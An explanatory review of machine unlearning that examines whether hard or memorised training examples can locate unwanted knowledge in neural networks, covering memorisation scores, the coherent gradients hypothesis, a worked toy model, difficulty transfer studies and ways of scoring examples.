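# Using hard or memorised training examples to find and remove unwanted knowledge from neural networks

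## What hard and memorised examples are, and why they might help remove unwanted knowledge

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove something from a neural network after training, such as a person's private data, a copyrighted book, a batch of wrong labels or instructions for making a weapon. The sure way is to delete the offending data and train again from the start. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) explains that people want an alternative because retraining can be expensive and finding the offending data can be a lot of work. Its example is tracking down every reference to Harry Potter in a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text.

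A network gets many training examples right because they resemble others, but it gets some right only because it trained on those exact examples. One family of shortcuts for removing unwanted knowledge relies on this difference. If the unwanted material consists mostly of examples the network had to learn individually, then removing what it learned from them might not do much harm to the rest of its knowledge.

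### How an example leaves a trace

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Large language models have billions of them. During training, the network makes predictions on a batch of examples, and a formula turns the errors into a single number, the loss. The training program then uses calculus to compute the gradient, which shows how much the loss would rise if each weight were increased slightly. It moves all the weights a small step in the opposite direction and repeats the process with the next batch, many thousands of times.

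Each example therefore pulls the weights in the direction that lowers its own loss. When many examples pull the same way, their pulls add up and the network learns a general feature that helps on all of them, such as a detector for fur. When almost no other example shares an example's pull, the network learns a specific feature that helps on that example and perhaps a few like it. Pulls can also conflict. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf et al., 2026) measures the angle between the update that one piece of text causes and the gradient of another. If the update points in the same direction as the other text's pull, the loss on that text falls. If it points in the opposite direction, the loss rises, and if the two are at right angles, the update changes the weights without affecting that loss.

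### The memorisation score

To find out whether a network memorised an example, compare models that trained on it with models that did not. The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman turned this comparison into a number, and Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated it on standard image collections. For example $i$, with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$, in a training set $S$:

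$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr_{h \leftarrow A(S)}[h(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr_{h \leftarrow A(S \setminus i)}[h(x_i) = y_i]$$

Here $A$ is the training procedure and $h$ is a model it produces. The formula uses probabilities because the starting weights and the order of the examples vary randomly between training runs.

In an invented example, a training set includes a photograph of a fox curled up so that only its back shows. Of 100 models trained on the full set, 98 classify the photograph as "fox". Of another 100 trained on the same set without the photograph, 31 do. The memorisation score is the difference between the two rates, 0.98 − 0.31 = 0.67. The first group's success comes partly from other fox pictures, but mostly from having trained on this one.

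*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) gives the more extreme example of a cat picture labelled "chair". A network can fit that label if the picture is in its training data but would never predict it otherwise, so the score is close to 1. An ordinary cat picture with the correct label scores close to 0, because models get it right either way.

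A score near 0 can also belong to an example that models get wrong even after training on it, though this is less common than one might expect. Feldman and Zhang note that standard training usually fits 95–100% of the training data. The first term of the formula is then close to 1, and the score comes out at roughly one minus the chance of getting the example right without training on it. This is why "hard" and "memorised" travel together in the literature: if the other examples do not help predict a label, the network has to memorise it. Nor is this a fringe phenomenon. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, about 32% of the training examples score 0.3 or more. (Estimating the scores takes thousands of training runs, and cheaper substitutes exist.)

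The formula is limited because it removes only one example at a time. If the training set contains two copies of the cat-chair picture, both score low, because removing either one leaves the other in place.

### Four things that go by the same name

A hard example, in the usual loose sense, is one that a network learns late, forgets easily, or gets wrong unless trained on it. At least four different kinds of example fit part of that description or are called "memorised", and they need different treatment.

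Mislabelled examples are the simplest kind of memorised example. If the errors are random, nothing else in the data supports the wrong label, so the network can learn it only by memorising it.

Atypical but correct examples score high for the same reason. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (2024) mentions a young adult with prostate cancer in a dataset where the patients are mostly older men. Deleting that patient as an oddity may remove the only evidence that the disease occurs in young people. It may be impossible to tell from the data alone which oddities are errors. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (2024) describes a region with only a few examples carrying two different labels, where a useful exception and a labelling mistake look alike. Feldman and Zhang found both exceptions and mistakes when they inspected the images with the highest memorisation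 scores.

Some correctly labelled, common examples are learned late because they are difficult. In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) combined MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and gave 10% of each a wrong label. A large share of the correctly labelled photographs took as long to learn as the wrongly labelled ones. CIFAR-10 has thousands of photographs of each kind, so learning from one helps the network with others. The network learns them late because photographs need more complex features than digits do, and those features are general. Removing everything the network learned late would therefore remove a good part of what it can do.

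Verbatim memorisation belongs to language models. Give the model the opening of a passage from its training data, and it continues the passage word for word. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, studied Pythia, a family of models with public training data, and counted a passage as memorised if the first 32 tokens led the model to produce the next 32 exactly. They sorted the results by cause:

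- recitation, where the text has at least six copies in the training data;
- reconstruction, where the text follows a pattern such as counting upwards, so that a model could produce it without ever having trained on it;
- recollection, which is everything else.

Recitation made up most of the memorised passages at every model size, and consisted largely of software licences, liturgy and web-page boilerplate. Recollection, which is the memorisation of rare text, grew from 4.5% of the memorised passages in the smallest model to 11.3% in the largest.

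So most text that these models memorise verbatim is common. It would probably also get a low memorisation score, because deleting one copy of a licence, for example, leaves thousands of others in the training data. Memorisation as defined by the formula is a different property from word-for-word output, and evidence about one does not carry over to the other without an argument.

A model can also reconstruct text exactly without having memorised it, because some text is predictable. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) propose comparing results on training text with results on similar text from outside the training data. They gave the model OLMo 2 32B the openings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it reproduced the next ten tokens. It did so about 24% as often for passages outside its training data as for passages inside it. About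 a quarter of the apparent memorisation at that length is therefore predictable prose.

### What removal has to achieve

The forget set contains the training examples whose influence someone wants to remove. The retain set contains the rest of the training data, and the model's performance on it should stay the same. Removal methods are usually judged against a model retrained from scratch on the retain set alone. The goal is to make the original model indistinguishable from the retrained one, using a fraction of the compute needed for retraining.

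Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, give the formal version. Since training involves chance, the comparison is between two distributions of models. For every set $B$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[\text{unlearned} \in B] \le e^{\epsilon} \Pr[\text{retrained} \in B] + \delta$$

and the same must hold with the two sides swapped. With $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ both zero the distributions are identical, and larger values allow more slack.

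The retrained model may well get forget-set examples right. Of 100 models that never trained on the photograph of the curled-up fox, 31 still recognised it, so a removal method that leaves a model unable to recognise it at all has removed too much. The method should remove only the extra success that came from training on the photograph. If an example has a memorisation score near 0, the original model already treats it much as the retrained model would, so there is almost nothing to remove.

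Researchers often check the result with a membership inference attack, which uses a model's behaviour to infer whether a given example was in its training data. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes a strong version, in which the attacker trains many reference models, some with the example and some without, and sees which group the model under test resembles.

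### The chain of assumptions

Put together, the idea runs like this:

1. Unwanted content is often idiosyncratic, meaning that it belongs to one example or a few and the rest of the data does not support it.
2. A network can get idiosyncratic content right only by memorising it.
3. Researchers can detect which examples a network has memorised.
4. They can then locate what those examples left in the weights and remove it, without much collateral damage (the loss of wanted knowledge or ability).

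Each of these is an assumption to test, and they are not equally safe.

The claim that idiosyncratic content requires memorisation is the safest, because it is close to true by definition. But it doesn't follow that memorised content is unwanted. The young cancer patient is memorised and wanted, and Feldman's long-tail theory holds that networks need to memorise such cases to do well on rare inputs. Memorisation is therefore at best a proxy for being unwanted.

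A randomly wrong label is idiosyncratic, but some unwanted content follows a pattern. If an annotator marked every wolf as a husky, the network would learn the error as a general feature. Each wrong label would then have a low memorisation score, because the network could predict it from the other wrong labels.

Detecting memorised examples works less well in practice than in principle, partly because different signs of memorisation do not always agree. Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 language models of up to a billion weights and found no correlation between how well membership inference worked on an example and how easily its text could be extracted from the model. Signs of memorisation might still help when nobody has a list of the examples to remove. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) points out that complete removal is impossible with no information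 about the forget set ("we cannot unlearn from nothing"), and these signs might supply some of that information.

Researchers have succeeded in locating and removing traces of memorised examples, but with drawbacks. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, removed parts of a language model's weights that matter little on average across the data. The model then recited far less of its training text, but it also got worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, ran related experiments on image classifiers and warn that such an operation removes memorised content in bulk, without letting anyone choose which examples to forget.

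Researchers disagree about whether memorisation makes removal easier or harder. Zhao and colleagues found that most methods do worse on more heavily memorised forget sets. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) found that heavier memorisation made forgetting faster in its experiments. The results may conflict partly because Zhao and colleagues measured closeness to the retrained model, while the later experiments measured how quickly the loss on the forget set rose. A method can raise that loss quickly and still produce a model that is far from the retrained one.

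### Three uses, and how well they fit

Wrong labels seem at first to fit the idea best. Random labelling errors are unwanted, and the network has to memorise them because they share no pattern. Each mislabelled example also has a true label to check the result against. Bernstein and colleagues gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images a wrong label, trained a classifier until it had fitted every one, and then removed the weight directions that mattered least for the data as a whole. When they edited certain layers, the network went back to giving many of those images their true label, at a rate well above chance.

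Private and copyrighted text only partly fits this description. A home address that appears in one forum post is idiosyncratic in the required sense, and its owner can identify it. But sentences from a famous novel also appear in reviews, quotations and fan sites, and the rights holder cannot list every quotation and reworking, as Liu observes of newspaper articles.

Hard or memorised examples are least suited to removing dangerous knowledge. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) ask in *Position* whether making a model forget how to help with bomb-making means blocking only step-by-step instructions or also the chemistry they rest on. That is a policy choice, which a list of training examples can't settle. Triantafillou and colleagues add that the aim here is to remove a whole body of knowledge using only a sample of it, and that matching a model retrained without the sample does not achieve this. If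 the sample consists of ordinary chemistry texts with memorisation scores near 0, the retrained model would have about as much chemistry knowledge as the original.

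## Why easy examples teach general features and hard ones specific features

*Coherent Gradients* (Chatterjee, 2020) tries to explain why neural networks learn general features from real data when they evidently have the capacity to memorise it. A network that classifies new photographs well when trained on correct labels can also fit a training set with randomly shuffled labels, which it can only do by memorising the label of each example.

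Chatterjee's answer, the coherent gradients hypothesis, is that training favours whatever many examples have in common, because similar examples have similar gradients and their pulls add up. Suppose the network can fit each of two examples, $a$ and $b$, in two equally good ways, one common to both and one peculiar to that example. The overall gradient is then

$$g = g_a + 2\,g_{ab} + g_b$$

where $g_{ab}$ is the common way and $g_a$ and $g_b$ are the peculiar ones. The weights move in proportion to $g$, so they move twice as far in the common direction. With a thousand similar examples they would move a thousand times as far.

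Learning is also faster when examples' gradients agree. A small training step lowers the loss in proportion to the squared length of the overall gradient. If $m$ examples have gradients of equal length, this squared length grows as $m^2$ when the gradients point the same way, but only as $m$ when they are at right angles to each other.

The hypothesis also predicts which examples have high memorisation scores. When the network fits an example through directions that thousands of others support, removing that example hardly changes those directions. The network still learns the feature, so the example's score is low. But if no other example supports the direction, the network never moves that way without this one, and the score is high.

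### A toy case with 100 examples

A made-up training set of 100 examples illustrates the mechanism. The model predicts a number for each example by adding a shared weight, which is used for every example, to a private weight, which is used only for that example. The correct label is +1 for every example, but the last one is mislabelled −1. All the weights start at zero, so every prediction starts at zero and differs from its label by 1.

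Under the usual squared-error loss, each example pulls on its two weights with a force equal to its remaining error. On the shared weight, 99 examples pull up and one pulls down, so the average pull is (99 − 1)/100 = 0.98. Only one example pulls on each private weight, so the average pull there is 1/100 = 0.01 in size. The mean squared pull, which ignores direction, is 1 for the shared weight and 0.01 for each private one. (Researchers use this second quantity to estimate loss curvature, which is how sharply the error rises when the weights move in a given direction.)

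If $t$ is the number of training steps multiplied by the step size, and the error is the label minus the prediction, then for small steps the errors shrink like this:

$$\text{ordinary example: } 0.98\,e^{-1.01t} + 0.02\,e^{-0.01t}$$

$$\text{mislabelled example: } 0.98\,e^{-1.01t} - 1.98\,e^{-0.01t}$$

The terms with 1.01 in the exponent decay about a hundred times faster, and they come almost entirely from the shared weight. With a step size of 0.1, the model gets within 0.1 of the right answer on the 99 ordinary examples after about 25 steps. It then predicts about +0.86 for the mislabelled example, close to its true label. That prediction turns negative after about 680 steps and comes within 0.1 of the wrong label after nearly 3,000.

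| Weight | Average pull at the start (size) | Mean squared pull at the start | Value after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.98 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Private, each ordinary example | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Private, mislabelled example | 0.01 | 0.01 | −1.97 |

The model has fitted the wrong label almost entirely through that example's private weight, which cancels the shared prediction and pushes the output to −1. Setting this weight to zero changes the prediction for the mislabelled example from −1 to +0.97 and leaves the other 99 predictions unchanged. A model retrained without the example would predict +0.99, so removal works almost perfectly in this toy case. A real network has no weights that obviously belong to one example, so finding the equivalent directions is a research problem.

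The result also depends on the wrong label being an isolated error. If ten mislabelled examples shared a mark that the model had a weight for, the average pull on that weight would be 0.1 instead of 0.01, and the model would learn the error much sooner. This is why poisoned examples that share a trigger can be easy to learn.

Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, analyse a similar case with four training examples, then add a second layer so that the product of two weights controls each feature. The gradient on each weight is proportional to the size of the other. Features with larger weights therefore grow faster, and the shared feature ends up far more dominant than in the one-layer model. If real networks behave this way, depth sharpens the separation between general and specific features.

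### Tests in real networks

Chatterjee tested the hypothesis on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, by shuffling the labels of a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the training images. The network eventually fitted every version perfectly, but it learned the correct labels faster than the shuffled ones. With a quarter or half of the labels shuffled, the correctly labelled examples produced most of the fall in loss at first, and the mislabelled examples produced most of it once the network had fitted the correct ones. These estimates come from a sample of 400 examples and 600 weights, and Chatterjee describes one of the comparisons as "somewhat significant but not overwhelmingly so".

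Changing the training procedure gives stronger evidence because it tests cause and effect. For every weight, Chatterjee clipped the most extreme gradient values in each batch of 100 examples, so that one or two outliers could not move the weight far. With two or more values clipped at each end, the network largely stopped memorising, as its training accuracy never rose above the share of correct labels.

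Chatterjee and Zielinski extended this to ImageNet with a method that needs less computation. They computed the gradient for each weight on three batches and used the median instead of the average, which discards a large gradient that appears in only one batch. When they replaced half the training photographs with random noise, the network trained with the median learned the real photographs but not the noise, while the network trained with the average learned both. *Generalization vs. Memorization in Autoregressive Deep Learning* (2025) credits this line of work with the first large-scale confirmation of the hypothesis.

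The median stopped the network from memorising noise but barely reduced its memorisation of unaltered photographs. On the photographs, the network still fitted nearly all of its training set, and the gap between training and test accuracy fell only from 47.2 to 43.3 percentage points. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, showed that the expected size of this gap equals the expected average memorisation score. Perhaps the median had less effect on photographs because even an unusual one pulls the network's weights partly in the same direction as others do, while random noise shares almost none of its pull with other examples.

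Chatterjee and Zielinski also tested what makes an example hard. They made two datasets of 500,000 training images each from ImageNet, one of easy images that a network reliably learns early and one of hard images that it reliably learns late. The gradients in the easy set agreed with each other much more. Yet when they trained a network on a single image at a time, the easy images took about as many steps to fit as the hard ones. Difficulty therefore depends on the rest of the training set as well as the image itself, so an image that is hard in one dataset could be easy in another.

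A network trained only on the hard images got 17% of new easy images right, compared with 71% for one trained on easy images. This is good evidence that networks learn general features poorly from hard examples. But ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so 17% is far above chance, and the network must have learned something general from the hard images.

The claim that hard examples are learned last needs qualifying, because no moment in training cleanly separates general learning from memorising. *Understanding Memorization from the Perspective of Optimization via Efficient Influence Estimation* (2021) reports that networks learn easy and difficult examples at the same time, but learn the difficult ones more slowly. In the toy case, too, the mislabelled example's private weight starts moving at the first step.

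### The pull of wrong labels

In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images a wrong label, trained a ResNet-9 image classifier on the result, and added up the gradients of the correctly and wrongly labelled examples separately. Between epochs 15 and 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the wrongly labelled examples contributed about as much total gradient as all the correctly labelled ones, or roughly nine times as much per example.

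The correctly and wrongly labelled examples also pushed the network's weights in largely opposite directions. The cosine similarity between their gradients, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones, stayed below −0.75 in every layer for most of epochs 10 to 30. Maini and colleagues say the network learned the wrong labels during this period, but they also report that its accuracy on those labels stayed under 20% until epoch 30, so the dates are rough.

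The toy case reproduces both findings if ten of its 100 examples are mislabelled. After the fast early phase, the remaining errors per example are in the ratio of 0.2 for correctly labelled examples to 1.8 for mislabelled ones. The 90 correctly labelled examples pull the shared weight up with a total force of 90 × 0.2 = 18, and the ten mislabelled ones pull it down with 10 × 1.8 = 18. The private weights add a little to each side, and the cosine similarity is −0.95.

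Some of this follows from arithmetic, because once the total gradient is small, any two groups that together make up the whole dataset must have nearly equal and opposite gradients. The measurements do show that wrong labels compete strongly with correct ones over the weights that both use. They are also consistent with the network then memorising the wrong labels through directions shared with fewer other examples, but they don't prove it.

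Researchers differ on how much harm this competition does. Maini and colleagues conclude that fitting wrong labels may be harmful. Chatterjee and Zielinski argue that the gradients of wrong examples are too weak to interfere much with the correct ones, although they note that test accuracy declines as a network learns wrong labels. The toy case suggests how both could be right. With ten wrong labels, the shared weight ends at 0.79 instead of 0.99. A new example would still get the correct label, but by a smaller margin, and in a real network some borderline cases would switch to the wrong label.

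Unusual examples can have large gradients even when their labels are correct. Maini and colleagues repeated the measurement without adding wrong labels, comparing typical images with unusual ones. The unusual images also contributed about as much total gradient as the typical ones, even though there were far fewer of them. A method that looks for unusually large gradients would therefore flag rare but correctly labelled photographs along with labelling mistakes.

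### When the easy feature is the wrong one

A feature that helps on many training examples may not be the one the network was meant to learn. If nearly all the cows in a training set are standing on grass, a green background helps identify them, and the network may learn to use it before it learns much about cows. The few pictures of cows on beaches are hard examples, and training on them weakens this shortcut. Removing what the network learned from them would make it rely more on the background.

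Simplicity bias is the tendency to learn simpler features first. Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, study it in a simplified version of the transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. The loss falls in a series of sudden drops, and at each drop the model learns one more feature, starting with the strongest. Early in learning, the weight $v$ on a feature of strength $\lambda$ grows according to

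$$\tau\,\frac{dv}{dt} = \lambda^2 v^2$$

where $\tau$ sets the time scale. A feature half as strong therefore takes about four times as long to get going. "Strength" here means how much of the variation in the data lies along the feature, which says nothing about whether the feature is the right one to use.

Gangavarapu and colleagues then tried to counteract the bias in real language models. They trained a small model briefly, tracked its loss on every example, and split the examples into those it learned quickly and those it learned slowly. When they fine-tuned other models (trained them further on a narrower task) with extra copies or variations of the slowly learned examples, accuracy on mathematical reasoning rose by up to 18% in relative terms. If those examples had taught only specific features, repeating them should not have helped on new problems. So slow learning is only weak evidence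 that an example's content is specific, at least in a dataset where most answers are correct.

### Does training on easy problems help with hard ones?

If easy examples teach general features, training a model on easy problems should also make it better at hard ones. Hase and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models trained on easy data did almost as well on hard questions as models trained on hard data. Later tests have given mixed results, which seem to depend largely on the kind of training.

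The most detailed test is by Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They estimated the difficulty of questions in six datasets from the answers of thousands of language models, using a method from school testing that rates questions and test-takers together. A model of ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $\beta$ correctly with probability

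$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}$$

In one study, researchers sorted each dataset into ten levels of difficulty, fine-tuned models on one level at a time, and tested them on the other nine. The training helped most on neighbouring levels. When the gap in difficulty was larger, accuracy often fell below that of the model before fine-tuning, whether the test examples were easier or harder than the training examples. On MMLU-Pro, a collection of exam-style questions, models trained on the easiest tenth did well on nearby levels, but their accuracy fell quickly from the middle of the range upwards.

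Kordi and colleagues suggest that earlier studies overestimated the transfer partly because they used human measures of difficulty, such as school grade. These measures match poorly with difficulty for models. For example, the number of reasoning steps in a problem had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty for models in one mathematics dataset and −0.08 in another.

These results all come from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers. Reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and a reward favours the correct ones, often transfers better from easy problems to hard ones. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that training on small problems improved results on larger ones with every method tried except plain supervised fine-tuning. In *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in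 the Era of Experience* (2026), models trained on Rubik's Cubes scrambled with at most three turns also solved some scrambled with four or five.

Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026), in *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, found that including hard problems in training could make a small model worse at solving hard problems. They used reinforcement learning to train models of 0.5 to 3 billion weights on competition mathematics problems with five difficulty levels. A 1.5-billion-weight model trained on levels 1 to 3 solved 14.9% of the level 5 problems, while one trained on all five levels solved 12.5%. The smaller number of examples does not explain the advantage, because training on a random selection of the same size gave worse results than training on the full set. They argue that such a small model almost never solves a very hard problem, so training on these problems gives it few correct answers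 to reinforce and a good deal of noise. They expect the pattern to reverse in models of 70 billion weights or more.

This may also be why their advice is the opposite of that from Gangavarapu and colleagues, who worked with models of similar size. In supervised fine-tuning, a hard problem comes with its solution, so a model can learn from problems it could never have solved itself.

Some evidence from reinforcement learning also points the other way. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), models trained on the hardest levels also handled simple problems and performed best overall, while models trained on easy levels did not improve on hard ones. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), which studies a method where a model learns from a teacher model's feedback on its own answers, found that training on only very easy or only very hard problems generally did worse than training on a varied mixture.

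An experiment with photographs comes closest to testing the distinction between general and specific features. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles images and text, on subsets of ImageNet of different difficulty. Training on hard images raised accuracy by 7.08% on ordinary test images but lowered it by 14.07% on ImageNet-R, which shows the same kinds of objects in drawings, sculptures and other renderings. Training on easy images kept accuracy stable on unfamiliar kinds of images but improved it less on ordinary ones. Images of medium difficulty gave the best balance.

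None of these experiments measured whether the model had memorised its hard examples. A difficult mathematics problem may use the same algebra as a thousand others, in which case it is hard for some reason other than being unique. We can therefore learn more from these results about the limits of using difficulty as a proxy for specific content than about coherent gradients.

### Do hard examples help or harm?

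According to Feldman's long-tail theory, fitting a training example may be worthwhile even when a network can do so only by memorising it. In this theory, each category is a mixture of subpopulations, such as different species of bird photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, so a training set will contain just one example of some of the rare ones.

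Such an example might represent a subpopulation that will turn up again in future data, in which case memorising its label improves accuracy on the later cases. Or it might be a freak that will never recur, in which case memorising it gains nothing. With only one example to go on, no learning method can tell which it is. The only way to avoid missing the useful cases is to memorise both kinds. Feldman's theorem puts a price on not doing so:

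$$\text{error} \ge \text{best possible error} + \tau_1 \times \mathbb{E}[\text{one-off examples the model gets wrong}]$$

Here $\tau_1$ is the average frequency of a subpopulation that appeared exactly once in the training data. Feldman considers a case with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, in which the second most common subpopulation is half as frequent as the first, the third is one-third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones from their subpopulation. A method that fails to fit them has an error about 7 percentage points above the best possible error of about 15%.

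The theory even justifies memorising some wrong labels. If an example is the only one of its kind, its label is the best available guess, even though it may be mistaken. Wrong labels on common kinds of examples are the safest to remove, because the network can work out the correct label from the other examples, and memorising the mistake is unnecessary and can do harm.

Feldman and Zhang tested the theory by deleting memorised examples and retraining. Removing the 32% of ImageNet examples with memorisation scores of 0.3 or more lowered accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 points when the same number were removed at random. The difference is modest, but the memorised group includes mislabelled images, which should reduce accuracy, so the correctly labelled ones probably help more than the group's average.

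In a more targeted experiment on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, Feldman and Zhang looked for memorised training images that strongly affected the network's accuracy on particular test images. They found 888 such test images, 774 of which depended strongly on just one training image. Retraining without the influential images lowered accuracy on the affected test images from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounted for almost all of the drop from 76.1% to 73.5% on the whole test set. The strongest links were nearly always between near-duplicates or photographs from the same session, which exaggerates the benefit of memorising, but more than 80% of the links were weaker and mostly joined images that merely looked alike.

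Memorised examples may also help a network with inputs that don't closely resemble them. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a network can handle new cases by combining what it memorised from rare examples with other features. However, a survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), cautions that memorising can reduce accuracy when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to typical datasets.

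*SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, points out that the memorisation score cannot separate useful one-off examples from useless ones. Telling them apart requires further information, such as the example's effect on test cases or a person's judgement.

The strongest evidence that correct but difficult examples can do harm comes from preference training, which teaches a language model to favour the kinds of answers people like. Each training example contains a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. It measured difficulty by training models on half of the data and computing their loss on the other half.

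In tests with four models and two datasets, training on only the easiest 50–60% of the examples produced better answers than training on all of them. On the larger dataset, leaving out the harder half raised one model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 12.5% with ordinary DPO to 28.9%. The method tends to produce longer answers, which may explain part of that gain, but the win rate also rose from 15.1% to 27.1% on a version of the test that corrects for length.

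Gao and colleagues tested whether the difficult examples were mislabelled by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in the hardest 40%, and saw no improvement. This rules out most of them being the wrong way round, but a sizeable minority could still be, because swapping every pair would then introduce more errors than it fixed. Swapping only the pairs that a separate scoring model marked as wrong raised the win rate only slightly, from 12.5% to 13.1%. Labelling errors are therefore unlikely to be the main cause.

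They propose instead that the difficult examples were too hard for the models to learn. This is supported by the share of the data that was best to train on, which rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion weights to 81% for one with 14 billion. A hard example that harms a small model may therefore help a larger one.

This partly reconciles Gao and colleagues' results with Feldman's theory. Feldman's theory concerns classifiers with enough capacity to fit almost all their training data, and memorising helps them on rare test cases. Gao and colleagues trained for a single pass through the data and measured average performance over 805 test prompts. That average could improve even if the model became worse at some rare kind of request.

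## How to score examples and choose which to use

To remove what a network memorised, one must first identify which training examples it memorised. Researchers have proposed at least a dozen scores for this. The most accurate take thousands of training runs, while the fastest need almost no computation beyond the run that produced the model. Most of these scores are similar for mislabelled examples and rare but correct ones, which makes the two hard to tell apart.

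### Training with and without the example

The memorisation score compares models trained on an example with models trained without it. Measuring one score to within about 0.1 takes around 100 training runs, so scoring a dataset of 50,000 examples one at a time would take about 5 million runs, which is impractical.

Feldman and Zhang got round this by training each model on a random 70% of the data. Any given example is then missing from about 30% of the models, so the same collection of models serves for every example at once. They trained 2,000 models for ImageNet and 4,000 each for MNIST and CIFAR-100. With 2,000 models, about 1,400 include a given example and 600 do not, and their bound on the standard error works out at

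$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{1400} + \tfrac{1}{600}} \approx 0.05$$

That is accurate enough to tell a score of 0.2 from one of 0.6, but not to rank examples with nearly equal scores. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* used only 100 models, each trained on 80% of the data. Each example is missing from the training data of only about 20 models, so its score is rough.

Feldman and Zhang also tried training the network once on all the examples and then retraining only its last layer on each random subset. This took much less compute, but it failed completely at detecting memorised examples, because most memorisation happens in the earlier layers, which had already been trained on every example.

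The consistency score, or C-score, uses only models that did not train on the example. *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the chance that such a model gets the example right, averaged over training sets of different sizes. Models can easily recognise an ordinary chair after training on a small sample of chairs, but have difficulty recognising the Iron Throne even after training on most of the dataset. Since networks fit nearly all their training data, a low C-score usually means a high memorisation score.

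The C-score takes even more compute. Jiang and colleagues trained 2,000 models for each of nine training-set sizes, from 10% to 90% of the data, and for ImageNet they had enough compute for only one size. But four common image networks ranked the CIFAR-10 examples in much the same order (correlations above 0.91), and the scores are published, so anyone working with these standard datasets can look them up.

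### Scores from a single training run

Examples that pull the network's weights in the same direction as many others are learned early, so learning time can be used to estimate this overlap with little compute. Learning time is the first epoch after which the network always gets the example right. It varies considerably between training runs. In their 2022 paper on second-split forgetting, Maini and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between learning times in runs that differed only in their random seed.

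Averaging over the whole run works better. The confidence-based C-proxy is the average probability that the network gives to an example's label:

$$\text{C-proxy}(i) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $T$ is the number of epochs and $p_t$ is the probability after epoch $t$. If the probabilities are 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 over four epochs, the example scores 0.45. An easy example with 0.8, 0.95, 0.99 and 0.99 scores 0.93. Cumulative accuracy is a cruder version that counts the share of epochs in which the network was right. Cumulative sample loss, which *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses, averages the loss instead, so it is high for hard examples.

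All three scores can be high or low for the wrong reason. A network can be slow to learn common, correctly labelled examples because they need complex features, as with the CIFAR-10 photographs mixed with handwritten digits.

Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, instead count forgetting events, in which the network gets an example right and later gets it wrong. They check an example only when it comes up in a training batch, so the count needs no calculations beyond the training run itself. About 92% of MNIST images, but only 31% of CIFAR-10 images, were not forgotten in any of five runs. The images forgotten most often tended to be unusual, such as a truck against a brown background. The count can be misleadingly low for an example that the network learns only at the very end of training, because little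 time remains in which to forget it.

Another approach is to measure how sharply the loss bends when the picture changes slightly. This input curvature is a different quantity from the loss curvature described earlier, which concerns changes to the weights. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, add a small random pattern $v$ to the pixels and see how much the gradient changes:

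$$\text{Curv}(x) = \text{average of } \left\| \nabla_x L(x + hv) - \nabla_x L(x) \right\|^2$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $h$ is a small number, and the average covers several random patterns and all the epochs. The idea is that the loss stays flat around an example the network learns from many similar ones, but changes abruptly near a single picture it has to learn as an exception.

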